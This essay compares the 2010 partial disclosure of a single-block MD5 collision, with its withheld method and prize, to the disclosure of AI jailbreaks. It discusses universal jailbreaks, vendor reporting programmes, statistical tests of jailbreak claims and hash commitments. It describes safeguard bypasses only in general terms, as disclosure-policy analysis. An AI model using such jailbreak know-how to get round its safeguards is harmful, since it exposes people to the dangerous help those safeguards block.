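# Withholding an attack method while offering a prize: the 2010 MD5 collision and the disclosure of AI jailbreaks

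## Hash collisions, jailbreaks and the ways to disclose an attack

MD5 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, the file's fingerprint. In December 2010 the cryptographers Tao Xie and Dengguo Feng published two different 64-byte messages with the same MD5 fingerprint. They withheld their method and offered US$10,000 for a different pair of the same length. In *Single-block collision attack on MD5*, Stevens (2012) quoted their reason for withholding it, "for security reasons", and took up the challenge.

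People who find ways around the safety measures of AI systems now face much the same decision. They can publish how the attack works, tell only the company concerned, or announce that the attack exists and withhold the method. Xie and Feng chose the last option and added a prize. Hash functions and AI systems fail in quite different ways, and whether this approach is a good model for AI depends on those differences.

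### Collisions, preimages and signatures

*The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* (Rivest, 1992) specifies a function that turns a message of any length into a 128-bit hash, intended for use in digital signatures. Signing software hashes a long document and applies the signer's private key to the hash rather than to the document itself. According to Stevens's *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks*, all major signature schemes work this way. A signature on one document is therefore equally valid for any other document with the same hash.

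A collision for a hash function H is a pair of different messages, m and m', with H(m) = H(m'). Such pairs must exist, because there are only 2^128 possible MD5 hashes and no limit on the number of messages. Security depends on nobody being able to find one. Stevens points out that since a colliding pair exists for every hash function, so does a trivial program that prints the pair, even if no one knows how to write it. Because a fast attack therefore always exists, cryptographers call a hash function collision resistant if no *known* method finds collisions faster than blind search. Whether a function qualifies thus depends partly on what people have discovered and told each other, and a secret method leaves everyone who doesn't know it uncertain whether the function still qualifies.

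In a preimage attack, the attacker starts from a hash value and looks for a message that produces it. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker starts from an existing message and looks for another with the same hash. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, called the difference between a second preimage and a collision "subtle, but crucial". Someone who can only make collisions has to prepare both messages together, and so cannot forge a match for an existing contract.

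*Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* (Hoffman and Schneier, 2005) gives the standard example of the danger. A contractor prepares two agreements with the same hash, one promising $10 for a job and the other $10,000. The client signs the $10 agreement. The contractor moves the signature to the $10,000 agreement, where it is still valid, and demands the larger sum. A client who has kept the original has a good defence, since two documents do not share a hash by accident and whoever wrote them must have planned the fraud. Automated systems are more vulnerable, because there may be no person paying enough attention to make that argument.

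Hoffman and Schneier reviewed seven uses of hash functions on the internet and judged that collisions threatened only two, signatures on messages and on certificates (the documents that vouch for a website's identity). This somewhat understated the threat, because other researchers had already shown in 2004 how to use MD5 collisions to fool software that checks whether a file is genuine. But they were right in general that a collision attack does damage where an attacker can write both inputs, and that a practical preimage attack would do far more damage.

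### Blocks, calls and powers of two

MD5 processes its input in blocks of 512 bits, or 64 bytes. It keeps a 128-bit state, which starts at a fixed public value. A routine called the compression function combines the state with the first block to produce a new state, then combines that with the next block, and so on. The state after the last block is the hash. Researchers measure the computation an attack needs in MD5 calls, each of which is one run of the compression function.

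MD5 pads a message before the first call to its compression function, and Rivest required padding even for a message that already fills its blocks exactly. A 64-byte message therefore takes two calls, one for the message and one for a block of padding, which is identical for every message of that length. If two 64-byte messages produce the same state after the first call, the second call gives them the same hash. For the same reason, an attacker can append the same text to both messages and they will still collide.

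The usual MD5 attack since 2004 uses two blocks. The first block of each message leaves a planned difference between the two hash states, and the second block cancels it. In a single-block collision, each message is only one 64-byte block, so any state difference the messages create must cancel within a single call to the compression function.

An attacker who knows nothing about the insides of a hash function can still find a collision by hashing random messages until two outputs match. This takes far fewer attempts than there are possible outputs, because any two of the hashes can match. Similarly, a group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, enough to make a shared birthday slightly more likely than not. Among q hashes there are about q²/2 pairs, and any given pair of 128-bit hashes matches with probability 1/2^128. At q = 2^64 there are about 2^127 pairs, so the expected number of matches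 is one half. For an n-bit hash, Stevens gives the average number of attempts as √(π/2) · 2^(n/2), which for MD5 is about 1.25 × 2^64. Blind search for a preimage, a message that hashes to one particular value, takes about 2^128 attempts because each attempt has to hit that value. Rivest conjectured in 1992 that finding a collision in MD5 would take about 2^64 operations and finding a preimage about 2^128.

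Small differences between exponents are easy to misread, since adding one to the exponent doubles the work and adding ten multiplies it by about a thousand. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2012), in *Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 and applications*, equated 2^39 calls with about a day on a standard quad-core PC. Xie, Liu and Feng (2013), in *Fast Collision Attack on MD5*, estimated that the 2010 attack took 2^47 calls. At the same pace, that would take about 256 days on one such PC, or about a day on 256 of them. Blind search, at 2^64 calls, would take one PC about 92,000 years.

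### How broken MD5 was by 2010

Cryptographers had found collisions in MD5's compression function as early as 1993, though not yet in MD5 as a whole. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published the first collisions for the full function in 2004, and the price fell almost every year after that. Stevens and colleagues collected the figures:

| Year | Cost of a collision in MD5 calls | In ordinary numbers |
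|---|---|---|
| before 2004 | 2^64 | 18 quintillion |
| 2004 | 2^40 | 1.1 trillion |
| 2005 | 2^37 | 137 billion |
| 2006 | 2^32 | 4.3 billion |
| 2007 | 2^25 | 34 million |
| 2008 | 2^21 | 2.1 million |
| 2009 | 2^16 | 66,000 |

These figures show how much computation an attack takes when the attacker can use as many blocks as is convenient. Stevens and colleagues warned that collisions of other lengths may take different amounts, and the table has no figure for a single-block collision.

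*Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms* (Turner and Chen, 2011) cites a 2006 attack that took about a minute on a notebook computer and a 2007 improvement that took ten seconds or less on a desktop processor. The code for the 2007 improvement was public. By the end of 2008, Sotirov and colleagues were describing making an MD5 collision as "a matter of seconds on a PC".

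Experts took longer to agree on what to do about this. In 2005 Hoffman and Schneier disagreed, and said so in their joint document. Schneier wanted everyone to start moving to a stronger hash function immediately, because he believed attacks only get better. Hoffman thought this might be unwise, since nobody had shown a collision attack doing discernible harm in the real world and it was not yet clear which replacement would be a good choice. Three years later Sotirov and colleagues used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate that all common web browsers trusted, which removed much of Hoffman's case for waiting.

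The CERT Coordination Center issued official advice the next day, 31 December, in *MD5 vulnerable to collision attacks* (2008). The center, based at Carnegie Mellon University, collects reports of security flaws and warns the public about them. It told developers, certificate issuers, website owners and users to avoid MD5 "in any capacity" and to regard it as "cryptographically broken and unsuitable for further use". In March 2011, Turner and Chen were more measured. They ruled out MD5 for signatures but saw no urgency in removing it from some other uses, and noted that the best preimage attack still had a complexity of about 2^123.4, which is impractical.

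In December 2010, an attacker could already make a colliding pair in seconds with free software, as long as the messages could be two blocks long. Xie and Feng withheld a way to make a shorter pair, which took far more computation. The stakes of their secrecy were therefore low. They may be higher with AI, where a withheld method may be all an attacker lacks to get dangerous help.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

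Companies that offer AI models to the public add safeguards meant to stop the system from giving harmful help. Some safeguards come from training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are filters, separate programs that check what users send and what the model sends back. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the system to do what its safeguards should prevent.

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and has trained it never to name the murderer. A reader who finds a way of asking that makes the chatbot name the murderer in one book has found a jailbreak, and if the same way of asking works for every book in the catalogue, the jailbreak is universal. On real systems, the forbidden subjects include making weapons and planning cyberattacks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reserve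 the term "universal" for jailbreaks that consistently break through safeguards across a wide variety of harmful queries.

The distinction matters because serious misuse usually takes more than one answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Davies contrasted a model that once says something toxic with a reusable recipe that carries a user through a harmful process needing many exchanges. A company can tolerate an occasional bad reply, but a recipe that keeps working is closer to what a cryptographer would call a break.

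Such recipes are not rare. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Davies reported that testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried, though the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Hours of skilled work are the field's closest equivalent to a count of MD5 calls, but they are a much rougher measure because they vary with the person doing the work and go out of date whenever the developer changes the safeguards.

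A jailbreak also differs from a conventional software flaw in an AI product. If a chatbot's website let one customer read another's conversations, a programmer would find the faulty code, correct it and test the fix. A jailbreak has no such faulty code behind it, and everything in the product may be running as its programmers intended. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) explains that attacks on AI systems exploit patterns the system has learned from large amounts of data, rather than instructions that a person wrote.

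In the early 2020s, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, analysed what this means for security. Its analysts expected repairs to machine-learning systems to be partial, and often to be expensive or reduce performance. They thought vendors might be unable or unwilling to repair some systems at all, and that a flaw might affect only one user's version of a system that adapts to its users. They also thought attacks on machine-learning systems were too brittle to be of much practical use, and were mainly valuable as warnings. That last judgement now looks wrong, given what Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, and the point about individual users applies less to a chatbot whose customers all use the same model. Whether repairs can be more than partial is still disputed. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave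 reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples.

The dispute may leave a researcher who finds a jailbreak with nowhere to report it. By Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Those programmes cover matters such as stolen company data and access to other people's accounts.

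### Full, coordinated and partial disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing the method, and often the code, for everyone at once. Stevens replied to Xie and Feng this way in 2012, publishing the paper *Single-block collision for MD5* along with the source code and a program ready to run on Windows. The main argument for full disclosure is that people who depend on a flawed system need to know about the flaw, and that a company has much less room for delay once everyone else knows too. Other researchers can also check the finding and build on it. CSET's analysis adds a reason specific to machine learning. If vendors often cannot repair their systems, users have to do more to protect themselves, so disclosures should inform users as well as vendors. The objection is that criminals read the same publications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a powerful jailbreak posted on social media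 would let criminals collect dangerous information from every affected model until the developers fixed the flaw.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can repair the flaw, then publishes after a repair or on an agreed date. The period before publication is called the embargo. Advocates argue that this approach shortens the time in which attackers know of a weakness and defenders have no answer to it, while still informing the public eventually. The CERT Coordination Center has worked this way since 1988. It takes in reports, helps the affected companies agree on repairs, and publishes an advisory afterwards, so that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the usual embargo as a few months, during which the finder could still alert other affected parties in private. Coordinated disclosure depends on the company that receives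 the report, and if that company does not answer, or the embargo has no end, the result is the same as not disclosing the flaw.

Much current thinking about reporting AI flaws starts from this model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute think that bounty programmes, in which a developer pays for flaws reported to it, could help with jailbreaks much as vulnerability disclosure has helped with ordinary software. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, written by specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy, proposes standard forms for reporting flaws and coordination centres for flaws that may affect many developers at once. No single developer is responsible for such a flaw, so it is harder to decide whom to tell than it is with most software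 bugs.

Partial disclosure means publishing that an attack exists, with or without proof, while withholding how it works. Its main justification is that a credible warning can prompt people to act before attackers can exploit the flaw. Sotirov and colleagues made this argument when they announced their forged certificate. They left out the critical details of their method to give certificate issuers time to stop using MD5, and released the full paper about ten weeks later. The drawback is that everyone else must decide how worried to be without being able to study the attack. The details can also stay secret permanently if nobody has promised to publish them.

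These options can be used in sequence, as the certificate case shows, and the argument for each depends on how soon a repair is possible and how much harm the method could do in the meantime. Xie and Feng combined partial disclosure with a public challenge. Their approach and the matters it left to be settled later can be divided into five parts, each of which may or may not work when the target is a deployed AI system.

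1. Proof without the method. Anyone could hash Xie and Feng's two messages and see that they matched, and the messages did not amount to instructions for making more. The proof of a jailbreak may be a dangerous answer, or the very input that produced it.
2. Secrecy. Withholding a method protects people only until someone else finds it, or finds another that does the same job. The simpler the techniques that suffice, the sooner that is likely to happen.
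3. The prize. Xie and Feng paid for a different attack, not for a repair. A similar offer aimed at a working AI system would reward people for finding new ways to misuse it.
4. The recipient. Rivest placed MD5 in the public domain, so there was no vendor to whom Xie and Feng could send the details for a repair. An AI system usually has a developer, though one jailbreak may work on the products of several.
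5. The fix and full publication. The remedy for MD5 was to stop using it. The developer of a hosted AI system can change its safeguards and then let the finder publish, but nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

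## The single-block MD5 collision, 2009 to 2013

### A forecast and a colliding pair

To find a collision in MD5, cryptographers usually choose a small difference between two messages, often only a few bits, and then search for a message in which that difference spreads through the 64 steps of the compression function and cancels out before the end. This happens only if particular bits in the calculation have particular values. *Attacks on hash functions and applications* (Stevens, 2012) lists 289 such conditions for the first block of the 2004 attack and 312 for the second. An attacker can build the message to satisfy most of them, but each condition left to chance holds about half the time and so roughly doubles the work.

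The amount of computation an attack needs therefore depends heavily on the input difference the attacker starts from. In *How To Find Weak Input Differences For MD5 Collision Attacks*, first posted on 30 May 2009, Xie and Feng tried to work out which differences were the most promising. They reported hundreds of thousands of candidates, many of them better than the difference used in the 2004 attack, and judged that a practical one-block attack was possible.

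On 25 December 2010 they posted a last revision, with a note reporting that they had found a one-block collision, which an earlier version had suggested in closing as hopeful but unfinished work. They added that this implied a new technique, since the result was "impossible to achieve by current attack techniques".

Xie and Feng's forecast had come true in about nineteen months, but their estimates of the computation needed deserve more caution. In the same paper, they estimated that a collision from one of their best differences would take at most 2^10 MD5 calls, about a thousand. Stevens thought this rested on "a rather optimistic cost function" and pointed out that the attack they had built, from less promising differences, took about 2^20.96 calls, some 2,000 times as many. In 2013, Xie and colleagues reported a two-block attack they had implemented that took about 2^18 calls, still 256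 times the 2009 estimate.

Xie and Feng (2010) issued the challenge in a separate short paper, *Construct MD5 Collisions Using Just A Single Block Of Message*. They published the colliding pair and gave other cryptographers two years, until 1 January 2013, to win the US$10,000.

Anyone can subtract one of the two colliding messages from the other and see which difference Xie and Feng used, but not how they found messages that met all the conditions, which is the hard part. According to Stevens, they described their method only as an "evolutionary approach".

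### Stevens's answer

Stevens posted his reply on 29 January 2012, thirteen months into the challenge and eleven months before the deadline. It contained a new colliding pair with a different message difference from Xie and Feng's. Stevens had written a new search algorithm and combined it with three known shortcuts. On average the attack took 2^49.8 calls.

Xie and Feng had stated that existing techniques could not produce a one-block collision. They were partly right, because Stevens needed a new algorithm. But it required only one new component alongside familiar ones, and the only work of theirs he had seen was the colliding pair and the earlier papers. Their method was therefore not the only way to produce such a collision.

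Stevens (2012) listed the 2010 collision in his slides *Cryptanalysis of MD5 & SHA-1* with the remark "no details published", and his own result as "challenge broken". No known source shows that anyone paid him the $10,000, and he mentioned no payment in the slides or on the web page where he released his code. In 2013, Xie and Feng, writing with Fanbao Liu, thanked him for his "hard work" and then explained why they were disappointed.

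### The attack held in reserve

That paper appeared on 30 March 2013, about three months after the deadline. In it, Xie and colleagues called it "a pity" that Stevens had not improved on their original attack, let alone produced "a completely new one". They also revealed that they had withheld a much faster attack, which needed about 2^41 calls, and had hoped someone else would find it.

The complaint about the amount of computation is accurate, but it has little to do with the challenge. Xie and Feng had asked for a different 64-byte collision. Stevens understood them to want a "new different" attack, and in 2013 Xie and Feng remembered asking for a "completely new" one. None of these descriptions requires the new attack to take less computation than the old one, and Stevens had produced a different collision well before the deadline.

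Whether his attack was completely new is harder to settle. Anyone could confirm from the two message pairs that his message difference was not the one Xie and Feng had used. But only Xie and Feng knew the 2010 search method, so only they could judge how closely his resembled it. Because they had required a new attack while keeping their own method secret, other cryptographers could not check their verdict.

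The 2013 paper seems to present a different attack from the 2010 one, rather than a delayed full disclosure of it. In their summary, Xie and colleagues distinguished between "our original one", at 2^47 calls, and the "very optimal solution that we preserved", at 2^41, and they presented the second. They explained how to choose a message difference by sorting the conditions into strong and weak ones, according to how hard they are to satisfy, and picking the difference that leaves the fewest strong ones. They did not mention the evolutionary approach or promise to explain how they had found the 2010 pair.

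Xie and Feng withheld their 2010 attack, someone else published a second, and in 2013 they published a third that made the first obsolete. The case is therefore not an example of researchers withholding a method for two years and then releasing it. The 2010 and 2013 attacks may well share techniques, in which case a reader of the 2013 paper would understand much of the 2010 attack.

It is also unclear when they found the faster attack. If they already had it in December 2010, they set the challenge knowing a far better method than the one they had used. If they found it later, they withheld it while other people were still working on the problem. Either way, cryptographers who took 2^47 as the state of the art would have overestimated the computation needed for a one-block collision.

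### What the attacks cost

The 2010 attack took 2^47 calls, and blind search would take 2^17, or about 131,000, times as many. Stevens's attack took 2^2.8, or almost seven, times as many calls as the 2010 attack. Xie and colleagues rounded his figure up to 2^50, which makes it eight times as many. The reserved attack took 1/64 (2^-6) as many calls as the 2010 attack and about 1/450 as many as Stevens's.

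| One-block attack | MD5 calls | In ordinary numbers | One quad-core PC | Saving over blind search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Feng, 2010 | 2^47 | 141 trillion | 256 days | 131,000 times |
| Stevens, 2012 | 2^49.8 | 980 trillion | 4.9 years | 19,000 times |
| Xie and colleagues, 2013 | 2^41 | 2.2 trillion | 4 days | 8.4 million times |

The times are rough and again assume 2^39 calls a day. Stevens wrote in his thesis that an attack of 2^39.1 calls would take about 35 hours on a single processor core. At that rate, a quad-core machine would be about three times as fast as the table assumes. Graphics cards could shorten the work further, though they are poorly suited to collision searches because the program keeps branching. Stevens wrote in 2012 that he would be "very happy" with a card about 20 times as fast as one core. If each core ran at the table's slower rate, such a card would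 take about 51 days to make 2^47 calls. A determined person with a moderate budget could have carried out any of these attacks.

Outsiders could check Stevens's figure because he released his program, and anyone with enough computers could run it and measure the average computation it needed. The 2010 pair proved that Xie and Feng had a working attack, but not how much computation they had used, so readers had to take their estimate of 2^47 on trust. That estimate is plausible, since Stevens came within a factor of seven of it with a different method.

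Cryptographers had learned to be careful with estimates of an attack's computation that nobody could check. For SHA-1, the hash function that many systems adopted after MD5, Stevens listed a claimed attack at 2^63 calls in 2005, another at 2^61 in 2007 and a paper at 2^52 in 2009. According to his later survey, the first two were never published and the third was withdrawn. In 2011 an internet standards document on SHA-1 still treated the first published attack, at 2^69, as the best one. That is about 131,000 times as many calls as the withdrawn paper claimed.

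### What a shorter collision was worth to an attacker

Whether Xie and Feng's "security reasons" justified withholding their method depends on what an attacker could have done with it in December 2010 that published methods did not already allow.

The fastest published attack, which uses two blocks, produces two files that are identical except for 128 random-looking bytes. The text before and after those bytes can be anything, as long as it is the same in both files. Cryptographers call this an identical-prefix collision. Stevens recalled that such collisions did not at first seem very harmful, because the differing part is gibberish. But researchers soon used them to make pairs of certificates with different keys, in 2005, and in 2006 to make pairs of Word, TIFF and PDF files that look different on screen.

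A chosen-prefix collision is more dangerous. The attacker starts with two quite different texts and computes a string of gibberish to add to each so that the two files have the same hash. Sotirov and colleagues forged their certificate this way in 2008. Shorter strings take more computation to find. Stevens estimated that a collision using up to nine blocks would take about 2^39.1 calls. The forged certificate had room for at most three blocks, which raised the number of calls to about 2^49 and required 5 terabytes of storage.

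So length can matter a great deal, but Xie and Feng's was not the first short attack of the dangerous kind. If it had been, secrecy would have been easy to defend. Stevens (2009) had announced a chosen-prefix collision with one collision block in *A Single Block Chosen Prefix Collision for MD5* on 2 June 2009, three days after Xie and Feng first posted their paper on weak differences and eighteen months before the challenge. It required a lot of computation, about 2^53.2 calls, but Stevens gave the time as about three days on 215 PlayStation 3 consoles.

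| Attack on MD5 | How the two messages begin | Shortest possible message | MD5 calls | One quad-core PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-block | identically | 128 bytes | 2^16 | a hundredth of a second |
| Chosen-prefix, up to nine collision blocks | differently | 640 bytes | 2^39 | 1 day |
| Chosen-prefix, up to three collision blocks | differently | 256 bytes | 2^49 | 2.8 years |
| Chosen-prefix, one collision block | differently | 128 bytes | 2^53.2 | 52 years |
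| Xie and Feng's one-block attack | identically | 64 bytes | 2^47 | 256 days |

A chosen-prefix attack needs some extra computed bits at the end of the block before the collision blocks, so even with a single collision block each message is at least two blocks, or 128 bytes, long. Before December 2010 nobody had published a way to make colliding messages of between 64 and 127 bytes. Xie and Feng's attack could make them, and it would also help with a longer file that had room for 64 bytes of gibberish in the right place but not for 128.

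Their attack was a poor choice for anything else. An attacker with room for 128 bytes could use the two-block attack, which took about two billion (2^31) times less work. An attacker who wanted two different texts needed a chosen-prefix collision, which Xie and Feng had not shown how to make.

It is hard to think of a system that was safe from every published attack but vulnerable to the one they withheld. It would have to still rely on MD5 two years after the CERT Coordination Center had told everyone to stop using it, let the attacker write both inputs, and have room for 64 bytes of gibberish but not 128. A short contract would not qualify, because the computed block takes up the whole of a 64-byte message. Stevens describes such blocks as unpredictable and mostly beyond the attacker's control, which makes them hard to hide in formatted data.

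Short cryptographic keys are a better candidate, since they are supposed to look random. Suppose a company approves 64-byte keys by recording their MD5 hashes. A dishonest employee could submit one key for approval and later install another with the same hash. But having created both keys, the employee would gain little from the swap except the chance to deny later which one had been in use.

Meanwhile, anyone who wanted to exploit MD5 could use free tools for more dangerous attacks without waiting for Xie and Feng to publish their method. As part of a project called HashClash, Stevens published programs for finding MD5 collisions and a graphical interface that carried out a chosen-prefix attack automatically.

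### The case for caution

The better argument for secrecy concerns the technique rather than the collision. Xie and Feng believed their technique was new, and researchers cannot know at once what else a new technique will break. It might have led to single-block chosen-prefix collisions that took little computation, or worked against SHA-1, which was still in wide use and, as Stevens explains, processes its input block by block, as MD5 does. His 2012 talk covered collision searches for both functions together, so it was reasonable to think a method might carry over.

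The history of MD5 also gave some reason to worry. Two-block collisions took so little computation by then because other researchers had kept improving on published work. Researchers might have improved the 2010 attack in the same way once its details were published, and Xie and Feng's own reserved attack shows that the work could be cut by at least another factor of 64. Real attackers also used MD5 collisions. Stevens lists a malicious Windows update, spread by the makers of the Flame malware, among the uses of chosen-prefix collisions.

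Xie and Feng's large stock of colliding messages would not make a second-preimage attack practical, although they wrote in 2009 that it would "greatly increase" the chance of finding a second preimage. Such an attack would threaten existing documents and so justify secrecy. Blind search for a second preimage takes about 2^128 attempts. Even if a few hundred thousand message differences (about 2^18) each saved as much work as possible, 2^110 attempts would remain. At 2^39 attempts a day, one PC would need 2^71 days.

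Events after 2012 offer a partial test of these fears. Stevens published a one-block attack with its code, and Xie and colleagues followed with one that took less computation. If one-block techniques had made other attacks on MD5 easier, the computation those attacks require should have fallen. In Stevens's survey, the best figures for 2020 are the same as those for 2009: 2^16 calls for an identical-prefix collision and 2^39 for a chosen-prefix one. He also wrote that no effective attack yet existed for finding preimages or second preimages. The test is only partial because the 2010 method may differ from both published ones. Xie and Feng also could not have known in 2010 how things would turn out.

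Their conduct is harder to reconcile with a serious fear of misuse. They offered money for another one-block attack, which is an odd thing to do if such attacks are dangerous. After Stevens publicly released a working program, they criticized his attack in their 2013 summary as too slow and insufficiently original, but did not object there to the release. They then presented an attack that needed about 450 times less computation than his.

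The two-year deadline seems to have been part of a contest among cryptographers more than an embargo to give people time to abandon MD5, though such an embargo would have been sensible. Xie and Feng did not protest when Stevens released his attack eleven months before the deadline. In 2013 they wrote of their hope that someone would find the better attack, but did not mention users who needed time. Researchers who withhold a method also keep their lead over others, and this may have mattered as much as security, though there is no direct evidence of it.

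In December 2010, a short delay was defensible as a precaution while Xie and Feng worked out how far their technique reached. The case for withholding the method indefinitely was much weaker, because almost anyone secrecy could have protected was already exposed to attacks that took a fraction of a second.

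## Proving that an attack exists without revealing it

### Two messages anyone can hash

Anyone could check Xie and Feng's claim to have an attack by copying the two 64-byte messages into two files, running an MD5 program on each and comparing the results. The check takes less than a second and gives the same answer on every computer, because Rivest's specification fixes every step of MD5. Stevens also listed the SHA-1 hashes of his own colliding pair. They differ, which rules out the crudest way to fake a collision, publishing the same file twice.

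The 2010 pair also shows that Xie and Feng had a method and not just a great deal of computing power. Blind search takes about 2^64 calls to MD5 only because the searcher can match any message with any other. Xie and Feng's messages differ in only a few bits. Someone who wants a pair with one particular difference has a single partner to try for each message. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 1/2^128, so the search takes about 2^128 attempts, more than anyone could have made.

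Publishing the pair did practically no harm, because attackers could already make other colliding pairs in seconds. But a published pair can do harm even if the method behind it stays secret. In 2004, researchers needed only such a pair to fool file-checking software.

### The wrong starting value of August 2004

The first announced MD5 collisions failed this check. On 16 August 2004, in *Collisions for Hash Functions MD4, MD5, HAVAL-128 and RIPEMD*, Wang, Feng and colleagues published pairs of messages that they believed had the same MD5 hash. Readers who hashed the messages found that the hashes in each pair didn't match. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the paper "odd" because it did not explain how they had produced the collision.

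That evening Rescorla (2004), in *A collision in MD5'*, explained what had gone wrong. Wang and colleagues' paper gave the messages as hexadecimal words, and MD5 reads the bytes of each word in reverse order. Reversing the bytes did not make the hashes match. Steve Burnett of Voltage Security then noticed that Wang and colleagues had also used the wrong byte order for the fixed value from which MD5 starts. With their starting value, the messages did collide. Rescorla called this variant MD5' and expected the attack to work on the real MD5, since there is nothing special about its starting value.

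Twenty-three minutes later he announced a test program in *Source code for MD5' collisions* (2004). The program computed different hashes for the two messages under ordinary MD5 and the same hash under MD5'.

Wang and her colleagues learned of the mistake around the time of the Crypto 2004 conference. Rose (2004) reported in *MD5 collisions?* that they produced two new collisions overnight, in contact with colleagues in China. The last revision of their paper is dated 17 August. On 20 August, Shalunov (2004) posted two colliding files to a security mailing list in *Re: SHA-0 Broken, MD5 Rumored Broken*, for anyone "still wondering whether the collision in MD5 is real".

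The new pairs were better evidence than the first ones would have been even without the mistake, because producing two more overnight showed that the team could repeat the method. Rose concluded that nobody could now doubt their ability to "find collisions at will". By his account, the first collision for a given starting value took them less than an hour and each further one about five minutes.

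Because the check is exact, outsiders could also find the mistake in the claim. All 128 bits matched when they used the wrong starting value, which could not have been an accident, so they knew within hours that the attack was real and the error was clerical. The published pairs also revealed the message differences, which later helped others reconstruct the method.

### What a jailbreak claim lacks

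For a jailbreak, the equivalent of a colliding pair is the input together with the answer it produced, and the finder often cannot safely publish either. The input is the method, and the answer may be what the safeguards are meant to prevent, such as working instructions for a weapon. If the finder blacks out the dangerous parts of the answer, readers can see that the chatbot did not refuse, but they cannot tell whether its instructions were correct.

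Even a complete transcript proves little, because anyone can fabricate one. A developer could in principle sign each answer digitally to prove that the words came from its system. But a chatbot will often repeat a passage that the user has supplied. To rule that out, readers would have to see the user's side of the conversation, which contains the jailbreak.

Repeating the test is less conclusive for a jailbreak than for an MD5 collision. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can succeed on one try and fail on the next. The developer can also change the model or its filters between tests. If a tester cannot reproduce the finder's result, the finder may have lied or been lucky, or the developer may have fixed the flaw. An open-weight model avoids part of this problem because a tester can keep an exact copy and make the random choices repeatable, but the copy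 does not include the filters that a company may put around a hosted model.

Someone also has to judge the answers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), offers a useful comparison from software security. The team works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and used one of them to look for flaws in widely used software. Many of the flaws make a program read or write the wrong part of its memory, an error that testing tools detect automatically. All 112 bugs that the team found with an earlier model and sent to the makers of the Firefox browser turned out to be real. Logic bugs are harder to confirm. A login page that lets in the wrong person may run without any visible fault, and only someone who knows what it should do can tell that it has failed. Jailbreaks are hard to confirm for the same reason, and the judge may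 also need to be an expert on the forbidden subject.

To test whether a jailbreak is universal, a tester needs a list of requests, a rule for what counts as success and a fixed number of tries per request. Two testers with different lists can reach opposite conclusions in good faith. This makes disputes likely, and one arose in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### Six successes in twenty tries

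Suppose a reader claims to have a universal jailbreak for the publisher's chatbot, which must never name the murderer in a detective novel. A tester picks 20 novels at random, tries the jailbreak once on each, and gets the right name 6 times. These numbers are invented.

The observed success rate is 30%, but 20 tries are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. With 60 successes in 200 tries, it would run from about 24% to 37%.

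The chatbot may also be guessing. If each novel has six suspects and the chatbot picks one at random, it will be right in 3.3 of 20 novels on average, and in six or more about 10% of the time. Six correct names are therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot revealed anything it knew. The equivalent on a real system is a fluent answer from a model that does not know the subject.

The chatbot might have named some of the murderers without the jailbreak, so the tester can check by asking about the same 20 novels without it. If the plain question never works, the jailbreak probably made a difference, because all six successes would come from the jailbreak by chance only about 1% of the time. If the plain question works three times, the evidence is much weaker, because at least six of the nine successes would come from the jailbreak by chance about 23% of the time.

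Selective reporting is harder to detect. Suppose the reader had privately tested ten useless phrasings on 20 novels each and reported only the best result. The chance that at least one would score six or more by guessing is about 66%. A tester who sees only the reported phrasing cannot know about the other nine, and should test it again on new novels.

If the successes are real, the danger depends partly on whether repeated attempts help. With an independent 30% chance of success on each try, someone who tries ten times on one novel has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But a 30% success rate could also come from six novels on which the jailbreak always works and 14 on which it never does, in which case trying again would not help. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one try per novel, and ten would be enough.

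The test rules out the claim that the jailbreak works nearly every time on nearly every novel, but not the weaker claim that it works on nearly every novel after enough attempts. Anyone who calls a jailbreak universal needs to say which they mean.

### Commitments

A commitment lets a finder prove later that a secret document existed at a certain time. For a jailbreak, it could work as follows.

1. The finder writes a document containing the jailbreak and the test results, and adds a long random string.
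2. The finder hashes the document with a strong hash function and publishes only the hash, in a place that independently records the date.
3. After the developer has repaired the flaw, the finder publishes the document.
4. Anyone can hash the document and compare the result with the hash published earlier.

The random string keeps people from guessing the contents. Without it, someone who suspected the document was one of a thousand texts could hash them all and look for a match.

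If the hashes agree, the document existed when the hash appeared and nobody has changed it since. This can settle who found a jailbreak first, or whether a finder improved a claim afterwards. But a matching hash does not show that the jailbreak works. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the files behind their own commitments "could be empty".

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially gave only to selected partners. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and maintainers had patched less than 1% of them. Carlini and colleagues therefore described several flaws only in general terms that day, and committed to more than a dozen reports and working attacks by publishing their SHA-3 hashes. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the maintainers.

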